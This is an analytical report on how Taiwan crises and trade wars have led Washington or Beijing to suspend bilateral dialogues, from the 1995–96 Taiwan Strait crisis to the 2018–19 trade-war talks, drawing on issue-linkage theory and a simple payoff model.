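# Taiwan crises and trade wars as triggers for suspending US–China cooperation

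## The channels between Washington and Beijing, and what it means to link issues

The US and Chinese governments talk through many regular channels, including presidential summits, ministerial dialogues, working groups, military talks and telephone lines. Since the 1990s, one government or the other has several times halted some of these channels over an unrelated dispute, usually about Taiwan or trade. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing responded with eight countermeasures that halted talks on climate, drugs and military safety. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Could a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs stop those talks too?

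In this report, a channel is any standing arrangement through which the two governments talk. A suspension is a halt to a channel or to cooperation that one side declares for a stated reason. A lapse is when a channel stops meeting and neither side announces that it has ended.

### What a halt costs, channel by channel

Leaders' meetings are the highest-level channel. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and both expected to meet again in Miami in December. Such summits create the bodies that do the detailed work. The May meeting led to a Board of Trade, whose officials first met by video on 13 November. A farm working group under the board had yet to hold its first session.

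Ministers meet less often, so one refusal can leave them with no meeting scheduled. China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart in November 2024. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the refusal as the first breakdown in those talks in a year. At lower levels, officers from both sides discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, and the two defence ministries hold regular Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT).

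Negotiators who suspend talks can later resume from the same draft text. They lose time, which matters most when something expires in the meantime, as the US–China tariff truce will on 10 January 2027 unless the two countries extend it. Suspending joint police work loses cases, because drug shipments move and fraud suspects scatter while requests go unanswered, and resuming cooperation a year later does not bring them back. When the two militaries cancel a safety meeting, their officers go into the next close encounter between warships or aircraft without having reviewed the last one together.

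A hotline can go unused for years and still be worth having, because it matters most in the few hours after a collision or an accident. Either government can disable it without a declaration by not answering. The AI arrangement of September 2026 includes a similar direct channel for reporting serious incidents, along with an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

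### Taiwan, in brief

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its territory. Since 1979, under its one-China policy, the United States has recognised the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China. It acknowledges but does not endorse the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and it keeps unofficial relations with Taipei.

Arms sales to Taiwan are the main dispute, and two American commitments on them are in tension. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Congress committed the United States to supplying the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself. In a 1982 joint communiqué with Beijing, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Washington has treated that intention as conditional on Beijing pursuing a peaceful settlement, a condition Beijing does not accept. So each time the executive branch formally notifies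 Congress of a planned sale, Washington can cite the Act and Beijing can cite the communiqué.

The wording on independence is watched just as closely. After the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign ministry reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that this is Washington's long-standing wording, that Beijing has sought the stronger "opposes", and that the account came only from Beijing.

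### Two kinds of linkage

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein 1980) defined linkage as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. Linkage can be an offer or a threat, and early scholars disagreed over which to study.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-publicised cases of linkage a country seemed to be using its bargaining power in one area to gain in others. They drew an additional rationale from the economics of exchange. Two governments may each want something that the other can give up with little loss, and combining two deals that are unattractive alone can leave both sides better off. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found some evidence that this works in negotiations over military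 alliances. Between 1860 and 1945, he found, offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely and the resulting alliances more credible. He found no such benefit for 1815 to 1859, though the sample was small. His cases concern offers, however, and tell us little about threats to withdraw existing cooperation.

Adding an issue to a negotiation can also prevent a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that it may produce joint gains, give the stronger party a one-sided gain, or shrink or eliminate the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Linking climate to Taiwan illustrates the last possibility. The two governments can find terms on methane that suit them both but have found none on sovereignty over Taiwan, so a negotiator who insists on settling both together will settle neither.

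Governments sometimes link issues without seeking leverage. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) attributed linkage to changes in what governments know and want. As their understanding changes, they redraw the boundaries of an "issue". He distinguished this substantive linkage from tactical linkage, which joins unrelated subjects for bargaining purposes. Stopping climate talks over a visit to Taiwan is tactical. Linking talks on AI safety to a dispute over advanced chips would be harder to classify, because AI systems run on those chips.

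The online essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes a threat from a refused favour by the default outcome, meaning what would have happened had no demand been made. A demand is extortion if resisting it leaves the target worse off than the default, and haggling if resisting leaves the target where it was. Washington and Beijing disagree about the default. Washington assumes that climate or military talks will go on, so it sees a suspension as taking something away. Beijing expects Washington to respect its position on Taiwan, and regards cooperation elsewhere as part of what it gives in return.

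In May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that China had signalled it could not approve a visit by a senior Pentagon official until Trump decided what to do about a stalled $14 billion weapons package for Taiwan. Gokce (2026) noted in *US plans to send high-level security delegation to China* that neither government had confirmed the visit. If the report was right, Beijing was withholding a new meeting, which is milder than closing an existing channel, but it attached the same condition.

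### When a threat to stop talking is believable

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of talks on drugs is worth 4 points to Washington and 2 to Beijing, and that an arms sale to Taiwan is worth 3 to Washington and −6 to Beijing. Beijing announces that it will stop the talks for a year if the sale goes ahead.

| Outcome | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| No sale, talks continue | 4 | 2 |
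| Sale, talks continue | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Sale, talks stop for a year | 3 | −6 |

If Washington believes the announcement, it drops the sale, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3. But once the sale has gone through, stopping the talks cannot undo it and lowers Beijing's payoff from −4 to −6. If Washington thinks one step ahead, it will therefore expect the talks to continue and will make the sale.

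The threat becomes credible when carrying it out brings Beijing a benefit worth more than 2. That benefit might be approval at home. If looking firm is worth 3 to China's leaders, a halt leaves them at −3, which is better than the −4 they get without one. The benefit might also be deterring the next sale. Avoiding a similar sale next year would be worth 6 to Beijing, so a halt now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding that sale by more than about 33 percentage points.

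The effect of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. Washington loses 4 points a year from a halt, so in one shorter than nine months it loses less than the 3 points it gains from the sale. Beijing loses only half a point in a three-month halt, so its threat to impose one is easy to believe but also easy to ignore. Stein observed that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the threatened action can be reversed, and gave killing hostages as an example of an irreversible one. Suspended talks can restart, so a government can halt them in anger and later limit its own losses by resuming them.

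If the sale is instead worth 5 to Washington, it will sell even if it fully believes the threat, because 5 is more than 4. The halt then has no deterrent effect, this year or next, and Beijing's main remaining reason to carry it out is its domestic audience. Threats that work never have to be carried out, so the historical record of suspensions over-represents threats that failed. By May 2026, the $14 billion package had been at the State Department for months, and Gokce's report gives no reason for the delay. If Beijing's objections were holding it up, that would be a successful linkage with no suspension to record.

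A hotline, unlike the drug talks, becomes more valuable during a crisis. If an ordinary year carries a 1-in-50 chance of an incident in which the line would spare each side a loss of 100 points, the line is worth 2 points a year to each. If a confrontation over Taiwan raises the chance to 1 in 10, the line is worth 10. Cutting it then frightens Washington more but also hurts Beijing more, and 3 points of approval at home no longer make up for the loss. A government that cuts a hotline then must be discounting the danger or betting that the other side fears it more.

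A further argument for linkage comes from models of repeated dealings, such as Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics*, in which governments punish a breach on one issue by ending cooperation on another. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking separate issues helps when both sides value one agreement too much to cheat on it, because the fear of losing it can also sustain a weaker agreement. Linkage has the opposite effect when the issues are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is going well. Losing both at once then hurts less than the two separate losses combined, which weakens the joint threat. The article suggests that in that case governments may do better to hand the issues to separate, independent agencies. That is close to a theoretical case for compartmentalization, the attempt to keep cooperation on one subject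 going whatever happens on the others.

### The oasis and the desert

Under President Joe Biden, Washington said it would compartmentalize climate. His climate envoy, John Kerry, visited the Chinese city of Tianjin in September 2021 and spoke by video with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. Wang told him that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. In the account that Rappler carried, Wang called this cooperation an oasis that the surrounding desert could soon swallow. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021) attributed the oasis image to the American side and reported that Wang used it to argue against them. Wang also urged Washington to stop treating China as a threat and a rival. The next day Yang Jiechi, the Communist Party's senior foreign policy official, blamed the strained relationship on American interference in China's internal affairs, according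 to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

Kerry replied that climate is "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of*). The case for his position is that warming harms both countries whoever is at fault over Taiwan, so a government that stops climate work to punish the other also harms itself. The argument for Beijing's position is that separating the issues favours Washington, which could restrict Chinese trade and technology and sell arms to Taiwan while cooperation continued on the subjects it cares about most.

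Beijing's complaint has some historical support, because the United States has linked issues when that suited it. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, describes how President Richard Nixon obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. Nixon faced similar textile competition from Taiwan and had similar leverage there, yet refused to link trade with security. Musgrave concludes that a president's freedom of action may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. Keeping issues separate is also a bargaining choice. Economists who study environmental agreements have even recommended linkage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe designs in which countries commit to negotiating on the environment and a related economic issue together.

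Neither government has strictly followed its doctrine. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian dismissed compartmentalization early on, according to Asia Society, but Kerry still visited China three times and held more than 20 virtual meetings with his counterpart. Five years after Tianjin, both positions are still recognisable, though in softer language. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences while they work together on the risks of AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi met Trump nine days later and offered deeper cooperation on drugs, repatriation and online fraud and closer coordination on AI safety, but warned that the United States must act properly on Taiwan to avoid major disruption. The US Commerce Department had issued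 new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the summit, which went ahead despite Beijing's objection.

### Six questions for every case

The same questions can be put to each episode, from the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 onwards.

1. What was the trigger? The event that a government names may differ from its motive.
2. Who acted? Washington has closed channels as well as Beijing.
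3. What stopped? A declared suspension, a single declined meeting and a lapse are different things, and press reports often use one word for all of them.
4. What continued? The channels that a government leaves open during a quarrel are evidence of which ones it would find costly to lose.
5. How long did the break last? The fairest measure runs from the last meeting before the halt to the first one after it, because an announced resumption can precede an actual meeting by months.
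6. What ended it? The candidates include a concession, a summit, a change of government and the passing of time. When several of these arrive together, the order of events alone cannot show which one mattered.

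## The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis

The 1995–96 crisis began on 22 May 1995, when the White House agreed to grant Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to attend a reunion at Cornell University, where he had been a graduate student. Over the next ten months Beijing cancelled visits, recalled its ambassador and fired ten missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region. The two governments stopped talking for only part of that time and had resumed talks before the most dangerous weeks.

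### An assurance withdrawn

In April 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. According to *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross 2000), Christopher mentioned that support for the visa was growing in Congress but did not suggest that the policy might change. Qian seems not to have passed that warning on, according to *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022). Chinese diplomats had told their leaders that Lee would not get in, so when Washington granted the visa, it damaged their standing as well as its own. Gunness and Saunders's study, written for the US National Defense University, draws on Qian's memoir, declassified intelligence, 29 interviews and *Beyond Tiananmen*, a history by Robert Suettinger, who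 handled Asia on the National Security Council staff during the crisis.

Taiwan had gone around the administration. In 1994 an institute funded by Lee's party, the Kuomintang, hired a Washington lobbying firm on a three-year, $4.5 million contract, and the firm concentrated on Congress. In May 1995 the Senate backed the visa 97–1 and the House backed it unanimously, both in nonbinding resolutions. (Ross gives the House vote as 360–0, but the combined total of 493–1 in the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Freedom and Security in U.S.-Taiwan Policy* implies 396–0.) National Security Council officials had argued against the visa, but President Bill Clinton gave way.

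Lee spoke at Cornell in June. The State Department had hoped to remove provocative language from his speech, but Taiwan's office in Washington gave it a copy only the day before. Lee referred repeatedly to the "Republic of China on Taiwan", a phrase that stressed the island's separate status.

Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States was the immediate trigger, but Beijing already objected to US policy on Taiwan. President George H. W. Bush had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992. In 1994 a Clinton administration policy review upgraded dealings with Taiwanese officials but limited their visas to short transit stops. Less than a year later, Washington broke that rule by granting Lee a visa. Chinese leaders saw a trend towards US support for Taiwan's independence. They could not undo the visit, but they wanted to prevent further steps.

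### What stopped

Beijing began with diplomatic steps, most of them within four weeks of the visa decision.

| What Beijing halted in 1995 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Visits to the United States by Defence Minister Chi Haotian and State Councillor Li Guixian | The two sides put off a new visit by Chi in March 1996 |
| All bilateral visits at vice-ministerial level and above | US Under Secretary of State Peter Tarnoff visited Beijing in late August 1995 |
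| Talks on arms proliferation, including expert talks on missile export controls, and on human rights | Both subjects were on the agenda of the October 1995 summit |
| The presence of its ambassador, Li Daoyu, whom it recalled on 16 June | He returned to Washington around the time of the summit |
| The semi-official dialogue with Taiwan | It had resumed by July 1999, when Beijing cancelled another senior meeting |

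Beijing also turned down American proposals for high-level talks to repair the damage. It detained Harry Wu, an American human rights activist, and let factories that made pirated compact discs reopen. Washington wanted Beijing's cooperation on human rights, piracy and missile exports, so Beijing could withhold it without losing much.

Washington also limited its contact with Taipei. Winston Lord, the senior State Department official for East Asia, blamed Taiwan's representative, Benjamin Lu, for the tone of the Cornell speech and refused to see him for a few months. Lower-level contacts continued, but Lord's refusal came just as China was preparing to put military pressure on Taiwan.

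### The missile tests

From 21 to 24 July 1995, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) fired six ballistic missiles into an area roughly 80 to 100 miles from Taiwan. It held live-fire exercises off the Chinese coast in August, and in November, before Taiwan's legislative elections, Chinese forces practised a landing on an island south of the strait. On 8 March 1996, two weeks before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, the PLA fired three missiles into waters near the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, followed by a fourth on 13 March.

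According to a declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency report cited by Gunness and Saunders, the PLA offered a small group of leaders several options before the July tests, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, chose one that was not the most aggressive. The decision was reportedly not unanimous. Press reports and other declassified intelligence indicate that President Jiang Zemin at first preferred a diplomatic response and changed his position under pressure from hardliners. Some scholars instead see agreement between civilian and military leaders. If hardliners did push Jiang, the domestic approval that makes a self-damaging threat believable was part of Beijing's calculation in 1995.

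The United States responded to the 1995 exercises with mild statements. After the March 1996 missile launches, Defense Secretary William Perry proposed sending a carrier group through the strait. His colleagues preferred something less provocative, and Clinton approved sending two groups but keeping them farther away. The *Independence* moved to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* sailed from the Persian Gulf at a deliberately slow pace and got only as far as the Philippines.

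China apparently cancelled further tests of missiles that would have flown directly over Taiwan. Ross suggests that Beijing thought the earlier launches had achieved their purpose or that the carriers had made it more cautious, and both explanations fit the record.

### Talks during the tests

The freeze on visits did not stop the two foreign ministers from meeting elsewhere. Christopher and Qian met in Brunei on 1 August 1995, less than four months after their April conversation. Beijing scheduled its military exercises close to meetings with US officials. The July exercises ended three days before the Brunei meeting, those in August overlapped with Tarnoff's visit, and those in November began while Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, was in Beijing to restart military talks. These meetings gave Chinese officials a chance to explain what the exercises meant.

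The most important meeting took place in Washington on 7 March 1996, when Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, had dinner with Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. Christopher and Perry joined them. The talks were already planned, as a White House review of China policy that winter had led to a plan for regular dialogue between Liu and Lake. The first missiles of the new round landed a few hours before the dinner. Perry called the launches reckless and warned that the United States had more than enough military power to protect its interests. Liu said China did not intend to attack Taiwan, but the Americans were not sure they could believe him.

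The dinner did not stop the tests, and two days later China announced new live-fire exercises. Liu's assurance matched what American analysts had concluded on their own, that this was a show of force by a military that could not invade Taiwan. A task force under the director of central intelligence had been working on the question since January. Clinton had also received a briefing in late February on military options up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. In that setting, a direct statement from Beijing was useful even to officials who doubted it, and the Americans could deliver their own warning without a public ultimatum.

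Washington also opened a channel with Taipei. On 11 March, Tarnoff and Sandy Berger, Lake's deputy, secretly met Ding Mou-shih, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, in New York. They explained the carrier deployment and asked Taiwan to cancel its planned exercises, and Ding agreed to delay them. One American official told Gunness and Saunders that Washington had given the Chinese embassy the reasons for the meeting and that the embassy did not complain.

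### Two recoveries

The 1995 break ended at a summit in New York on 24 October, five months after the visa decision. Beijing had wanted a fourth joint communiqué that dealt with visits by Taiwan's leaders and committed Washington to opposing independence, but did not get one. In Brunei, Christopher delivered a confidential letter in which Clinton said that the United States opposed Taiwan's independence and did not support its membership in the UN. According to Ross, presidents since Richard Nixon had given essentially the same private assurances. Christopher added that any future visits would be personal, unofficial and rare.

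By September the State Department was refusing any communiqué on Taiwan and saying that a summit required the two sides to "get beyond" the subject. On 27 September Qian told Christopher that China would suspend its nuclear energy assistance to Iran. According to Ross, Qian had received no American concession on Taiwan in return. Five days later the two governments announced the summit, an unofficial meeting rather than the state visit Beijing had wanted.

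Qian wrote in his memoir that in August Tarnoff offered concrete limits on visits by Taiwan's leaders, and that this largely satisfied Beijing and led it to restore high-level contacts. In the American accounts, including Suettinger's, Tarnoff only repeated what Christopher had said in Brunei. Each version favours its author's government. The official papers may eventually settle the matter, but according to the Clinton Library's *Lee Teng-hui President Taiwan*, many records in its collection on Lee's visits remain closed for national security reasons.

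Ross argues that Beijing was also flexible because Taiwan was to elect a new legislature on 2 December, and Beijing wanted calm relations with Washington while it put pressure on the island. On this reading, Beijing had postponed the dispute until its bargaining position improved. That would explain why the summit did so little to prevent the crisis of March 1996, even though it restored most of the suspended channels.

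Repairing relations after March took longer and required more concessions from Washington. In Beijing in July 1996, Lake proposed an exchange of state visits, which Clinton and Jiang agreed to in Manila that November. Jiang visited Washington in October 1997, and Clinton visited China in June 1998. This time the administration did not insist that Beijing set Taiwan aside first. In 1997 Clinton privately assured Jiang that the United States did not support a two-China policy, independence for Taiwan, or its membership of international organisations made up of states. His officials then repeated this in public. In Shanghai on 30 June 1998, Clinton became the first American president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. China let him give an unedited speech on Chinese television and agreed that the two countries would stop aiming nuclear weapons at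 each other.

Beijing got a public statement, but its wording, "does not support", was weaker than the "opposed" in Clinton's confidential 1995 letter.

### A military channel after the crisis

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement followed in 1998, and the events of 1995–96 suggest why both militaries could use it. China launched the July missiles with little warning and no direct communication with the United States. In December 1995 the *Nimitz* sailed through the Taiwan Strait to avoid bad weather, the first American carrier to do so since 1979, and US officials believed that China's leaders did not know it was there. On 22 March 1996, with Chinese forces still exercising near Taiwan, the two governments postponed Chi Haotian's visit, and each claimed to have proposed the delay. Diplomats could explain their governments' intentions to each other, but naval and air officers who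 might meet at close range had no regular forum for discussing safety.

The agreement gave them one. Neither Ross nor Gunness and Saunders discuss it, so the evidence that it grew out of the crisis is its timing and purpose. It provides for meetings, not a hotline, so it would have been of little use during the March 1996 tests. Beijing called off meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

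### Caution over visits, closer defence ties

American officials may have learned from the crisis how much harm a visit could do. In January 1997 Taiwan's vice president, Lien Chan, had to cut short a stop in Los Angeles after his spokesman met reporters at the airport. When Lee passed through Hawaii later that year, Washington told him not to schedule meetings with state officials. The administration refused to sell arms to a Taiwanese delegation in late March 1996. Stanley Roth, Clinton's nominee for the top State Department post on East Asia, told the Senate in 1997 that the Cornell visa had been a "serious mistake".

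The diplomatic freeze alone explains little of this. It had been over for about three months when the administration approved transit stops for Taiwan's vice president, Li Yuan-zu, in January 1996, despite Chinese protests. The stricter limits came after the March missile tests. Many officials had also opposed Lee's visa from the start, so they needed little persuading to return to the earlier policy. For that reason, Ross concludes that the whole confrontation was avoidable. Chinese leaders, however, believed that a milder response would not have got Washington's attention.

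The other reading is that the crisis brought the American and Taiwanese militaries closer together. Pentagon officials were alarmed by how little they had talked to their Taiwanese counterparts. Afterwards, the two sides began regular discussions of how each would act in a war, shared more intelligence on Chinese forces, and kept the channel that Berger and Ding had opened. Gunness and Saunders wrote in 2022 that Taiwan's defence budget limited arms sales more than American reluctance did. The Pentagon commissioned their study, which focuses on cooperation with Taiwan. China's growing military power would also have pushed the two sides together in any case. But Ross had already described the shift in 2000, when China's military was much weaker, and he traced it to the confrontation.

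The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the government. The White House and the State Department controlled visits and became more careful about them, while the Pentagon built up contacts that drew less public attention. In July 1999 Lee described ties with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Clinton telephoned Jiang to reaffirm the one-China policy and postponed a Defense Department arms sales mission to Taiwan. Beijing cancelled upcoming talks with Taipei, but Clinton and Jiang met in New Zealand that September.

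## Dialogues during the 2018–19 trade war

After the 1995–96 crisis, Clinton and Jiang repaired relations mainly through visits. In the next decade the two governments began holding regularly scheduled talks. From 2006 the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier met twice a year in the Strategic Economic Dialogue. President Barack Obama's administration added a track on foreign policy and security, and the combined talks ran every year from 2009 to 2016, despite growing tension over the South China Sea (Tiezzi 2023, *The Rise and Fall of China-US Dialogues*). They took place even in 2010, when China cut off military contact for nearly a year over an American arms sale to Taiwan (*Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust*, The Diplomat, 2018).

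Trump and Xi at first planned to expand these talks. In April 2017, at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, they replaced the annual dialogue with four, each led by cabinet-level officials and meant to meet every year. The trade war began in earnest in July 2018, when the two countries started raising tariffs on each other's goods. By the time they signed a partial deal in January 2020, none of the four dialogues was still meeting.

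### Four dialogues, five meetings

| Dialogue | Meetings | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | July 2017 | The US Treasury had stopped pursuing it by November 2017 |
| Social and cultural | 28 September 2017 | Lapsed |
| Law enforcement and cybersecurity | 4 October 2017 | Lapsed |
| Diplomatic and security | 21 June 2017 and 9 November 2018 | Met a second time after a postponement, then lapsed |

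All four dialogues held their first round in the months before Trump's state visit to Beijing in November 2017, and the White House said the talks were meant to prepare for it. After the visit, neither side faced a deadline for a second round.

The economic dialogue was the first to stop. Its only session produced little beyond a shared aim of reducing the US trade deficit, which Fortune (2017) called a rare point of consensus. On 30 November 2017 David Malpass, a senior US Treasury official, told the *Financial Times* that the dialogue was "stalled" and that Washington had no plans to revive it. The administration complained that the trade imbalance had grown and that Beijing was reversing its market reforms, according to China-US Focus' *Trump puts talks to boost China economic ties on ice* (2017).

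Beijing seems to have wanted to continue the economic dialogue. *US-China Cabinet-Level Talks in Limbo Amid Trade Dispute* (Ching 2018) reported that in February 2018 Yang Jiechi, then China's senior diplomat, said both countries had agreed to resume it as soon as possible, but the State Department did not mention this in its public statements. When Malpass suggested in March that the dialogue was over, a Treasury spokesman denied the same day that the department had discontinued it, but said its focus was now on frequent private talks between the secretary and senior Chinese officials (*U.S. official*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The Treasury had therefore changed how it talked to Beijing months before the main tariff rounds began.

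Less is documented about the law enforcement and social dialogues. At the law enforcement meeting in October 2017, the two sides agreed to set up a process for issuing travel documents within 30 days to people either country had ordered to leave, once their identity was verified. They also planned to exchange intelligence on drug trafficking and to keep using an existing hotline for serious cyber incidents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), both intended to make enough progress to allow another round in 2018. Neither that round nor a second social dialogue took place. Tiezzi writes that the two "died quiet deaths, with no formal announcements".

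The evidence that Washington neglected the lapsed dialogues is strong only for the economic one. Washington did cut off some contacts outright in 2018 and 2020, but nobody has shown that Beijing asked for new dates for the lapsed dialogues and Washington refused. The first social dialogue took place in Washington, so China would have hosted the next one under the rotation that the older dialogues had followed.

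### Two weeks in September 2018

By contrast, Chinese officials were still preparing for the diplomatic and security dialogue well into the trade war. On 7 September 2018 Trump threatened tariffs on $267 billion of Chinese goods, on top of $200 billion already planned. Over the next two days a Chinese vice foreign minister, Zheng Zeguang, was in Washington to prepare a second round of the dialogue, due in Beijing in mid-October. Within three weeks the round had been called off, after Washington imposed tariffs, sanctioned a Chinese military body and announced an arms sale to Taiwan. Press reports tended not to distinguish between the three, but the chronology in *A Deal is Struck in Buenos Aires* (Glaser and Flaherty, 2019) makes it possible to separate them.

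On 17 September 2018 Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods, to start a week later, and China announced tariffs on $60 billion of American goods. Liu He, the vice premier in charge of trade talks, had been planning to meet Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin in Washington later that month, but Xi cancelled the trip. The tariffs did lead Beijing to call off a meeting, but the meeting was about trade.

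On 20 September the State Department sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, the weapons-buying arm of the People's Liberation Army, and its director, Li Shangfu, for buying Su-35 fighters and an S-400 air defence system from Russia. A 2017 US law requires sanctions on anyone who does significant business with certain Russian arms suppliers. On 22 September China's defence ministry recalled the navy's commander, Vice-Admiral Shen Jinlong, who was attending a symposium in the United States. It also postponed talks between the two militaries' joint staff departments, due in Beijing from 25 to 27 September.

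In a statement on 22 September, the ministry described both steps as its response to the sanctions, according to *US is to blame for deterioration of Sino-US military relations* (Zhang, 2018). The dates support Beijing's explanation. Shen was still in the United States five days after the tariff announcement, and Washington did not notify Congress of the Taiwan sale, $330 million of spare parts for F-16s and other aircraft, until 24 September.

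Beijing also demanded that Washington cancel the arms sale and warned of "severe damage" to relations (Daily Sabah, 2018). On 27 September a defence ministry spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, said the sale would harm military ties, but he did not link any particular cancellation to it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military demands rational, mature action from US* (2018). On 25 September China had refused to let the USS *Wasp*, an amphibious assault ship, visit Hong Kong, its first such refusal since 2016. The Diplomat linked the refusal to the arms sale, while ChinaFile attributed it to the sanctions. China's foreign ministry said only that it considered each request case by case.

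### Who called off the security dialogue?

On 30 September 2018, a US official told Reuters that China had cancelled the October meeting with Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, but did not know why (*China cancels security talks with United States*, 2018). The *New York Times* reported that China would not make a senior military officer available. CNN reported that Mattis himself had pulled out (*US Secretary of Defense Mattis cancels trip to Beijing amid worsening ties*, 2018). China's foreign ministry said that Washington had asked for a later date, and its spokeswoman Hua Chunying called the claim that China had proposed the delay "very irresponsible" (Teng, *Beijing Blames U.S. for Delay in Security Talks*, 2018).

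All of these accounts could be true. If Beijing told Washington that Defence Minister Wei Fenghe was busy, Mattis had no counterpart to meet, and his staff had good reason to drop the trip and ask for another date. Sinocism (2018), a newsletter on Chinese politics, reported hearing much the same and attributed it to anger over the sanctions. Because Beijing never declared a suspension, it could later attend the dialogue without reversing a public position.

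The motive for the cancellation can only be inferred. A US official quoted by the New Straits Times (2018) could not say which event had provoked it but thought the sanctions had upset China most. PBS instead blamed the arms sale and a near collision in the South China Sea, where a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur*. The near collision happened on 30 September, the same day US officials disclosed the cancellation, so it probably did not cause the decision.

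Relations worsened for another week. On 4 October Vice President Mike Pence accused China of interfering in American politics, and when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited Beijing four days later, Xi refused to see him. The two defence ministers then talked for 90 minutes in Singapore on 18 October. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 1 November, their first known call in several months. The security dialogue took place on 9 November, in Washington instead of Beijing and about four weeks late. On 21 November the aircraft carrier USS *Ronald Reagan* docked in Hong Kong.

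Washington had not met Beijing's demands. It kept the sanctions in place, and the Taiwan sale won de facto approval from Congress on 26 October, two weeks before the dialogue met. The best explanation for the recovery is the approaching summit in Buenos Aires. The ministers spent less than two hours on subjects from North Korea to Xinjiang, and Glaser and Flaherty suspect that the two sides did little more than exchange talking points. Glaser and Flaherty argue that, for Beijing, holding the meeting was enough to show that relations had improved before the presidents met. Tiezzi writes that China ended the dialogue after the sanctions and the arms sale, but this account omits the second round, which was the last.

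### The fentanyl promise in Buenos Aires

Trump and Xi met over dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018 and agreed to pause new tariffs. Washington would keep its tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 percent instead of raising it to 25 percent in January. The White House gave negotiators 90 days to reach a deal, but China's account of the dinner mentioned no deadline.

Xi also made a promise on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Governments usually control drugs one substance at a time, so a chemist can alter the molecule slightly and sell a version not yet on the list. Controlling fentanyl-type substances as a class closes that gap. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding the President's Working Dinner with China* introduced the promise with "very importantly" and called it a "wonderful humanitarian gesture".

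Chinese accounts varied. Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of stronger law enforcement and anti-drug cooperation, including on fentanyl. But CNN's *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance after talks with US* quoted a foreign ministry statement that China had decided to control "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and would begin revising its laws.

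Xi's promise to control fentanyl may have been a case of linkage, although neither government called it a condition of the truce. Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro said that Xi opened the dinner with a 30-minute account of what China would do, which apparently persuaded Trump to accept a truce. The examples that Glaser and Flaherty give from that account concern technology transfer, cyber theft and market access, not fentanyl, but the promise did come as part of a package. According to the White House, Xi also said he was willing to approve the American chip company Qualcomm's purchase of its Dutch rival NXP, which China had not previously approved. Controlling fentanyl required little sacrifice from Beijing and was valuable to Trump, which fits the kind of exchange that Tollison and Willett described.

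A comparison with the law enforcement dialogue supports the same conclusion. That dialogue covered fentanyl in October 2017, when no large tariff increase was pending, and produced a list of possible ways to cooperate. Fourteen months later, with a tariff increase a month away, Xi agreed at a dinner with Trump to control fentanyl substances as a class. The tariff threat may not fully explain the difference, because leaders can settle things that ministers cannot, and Xi may have been more willing to agree when a president was asking.

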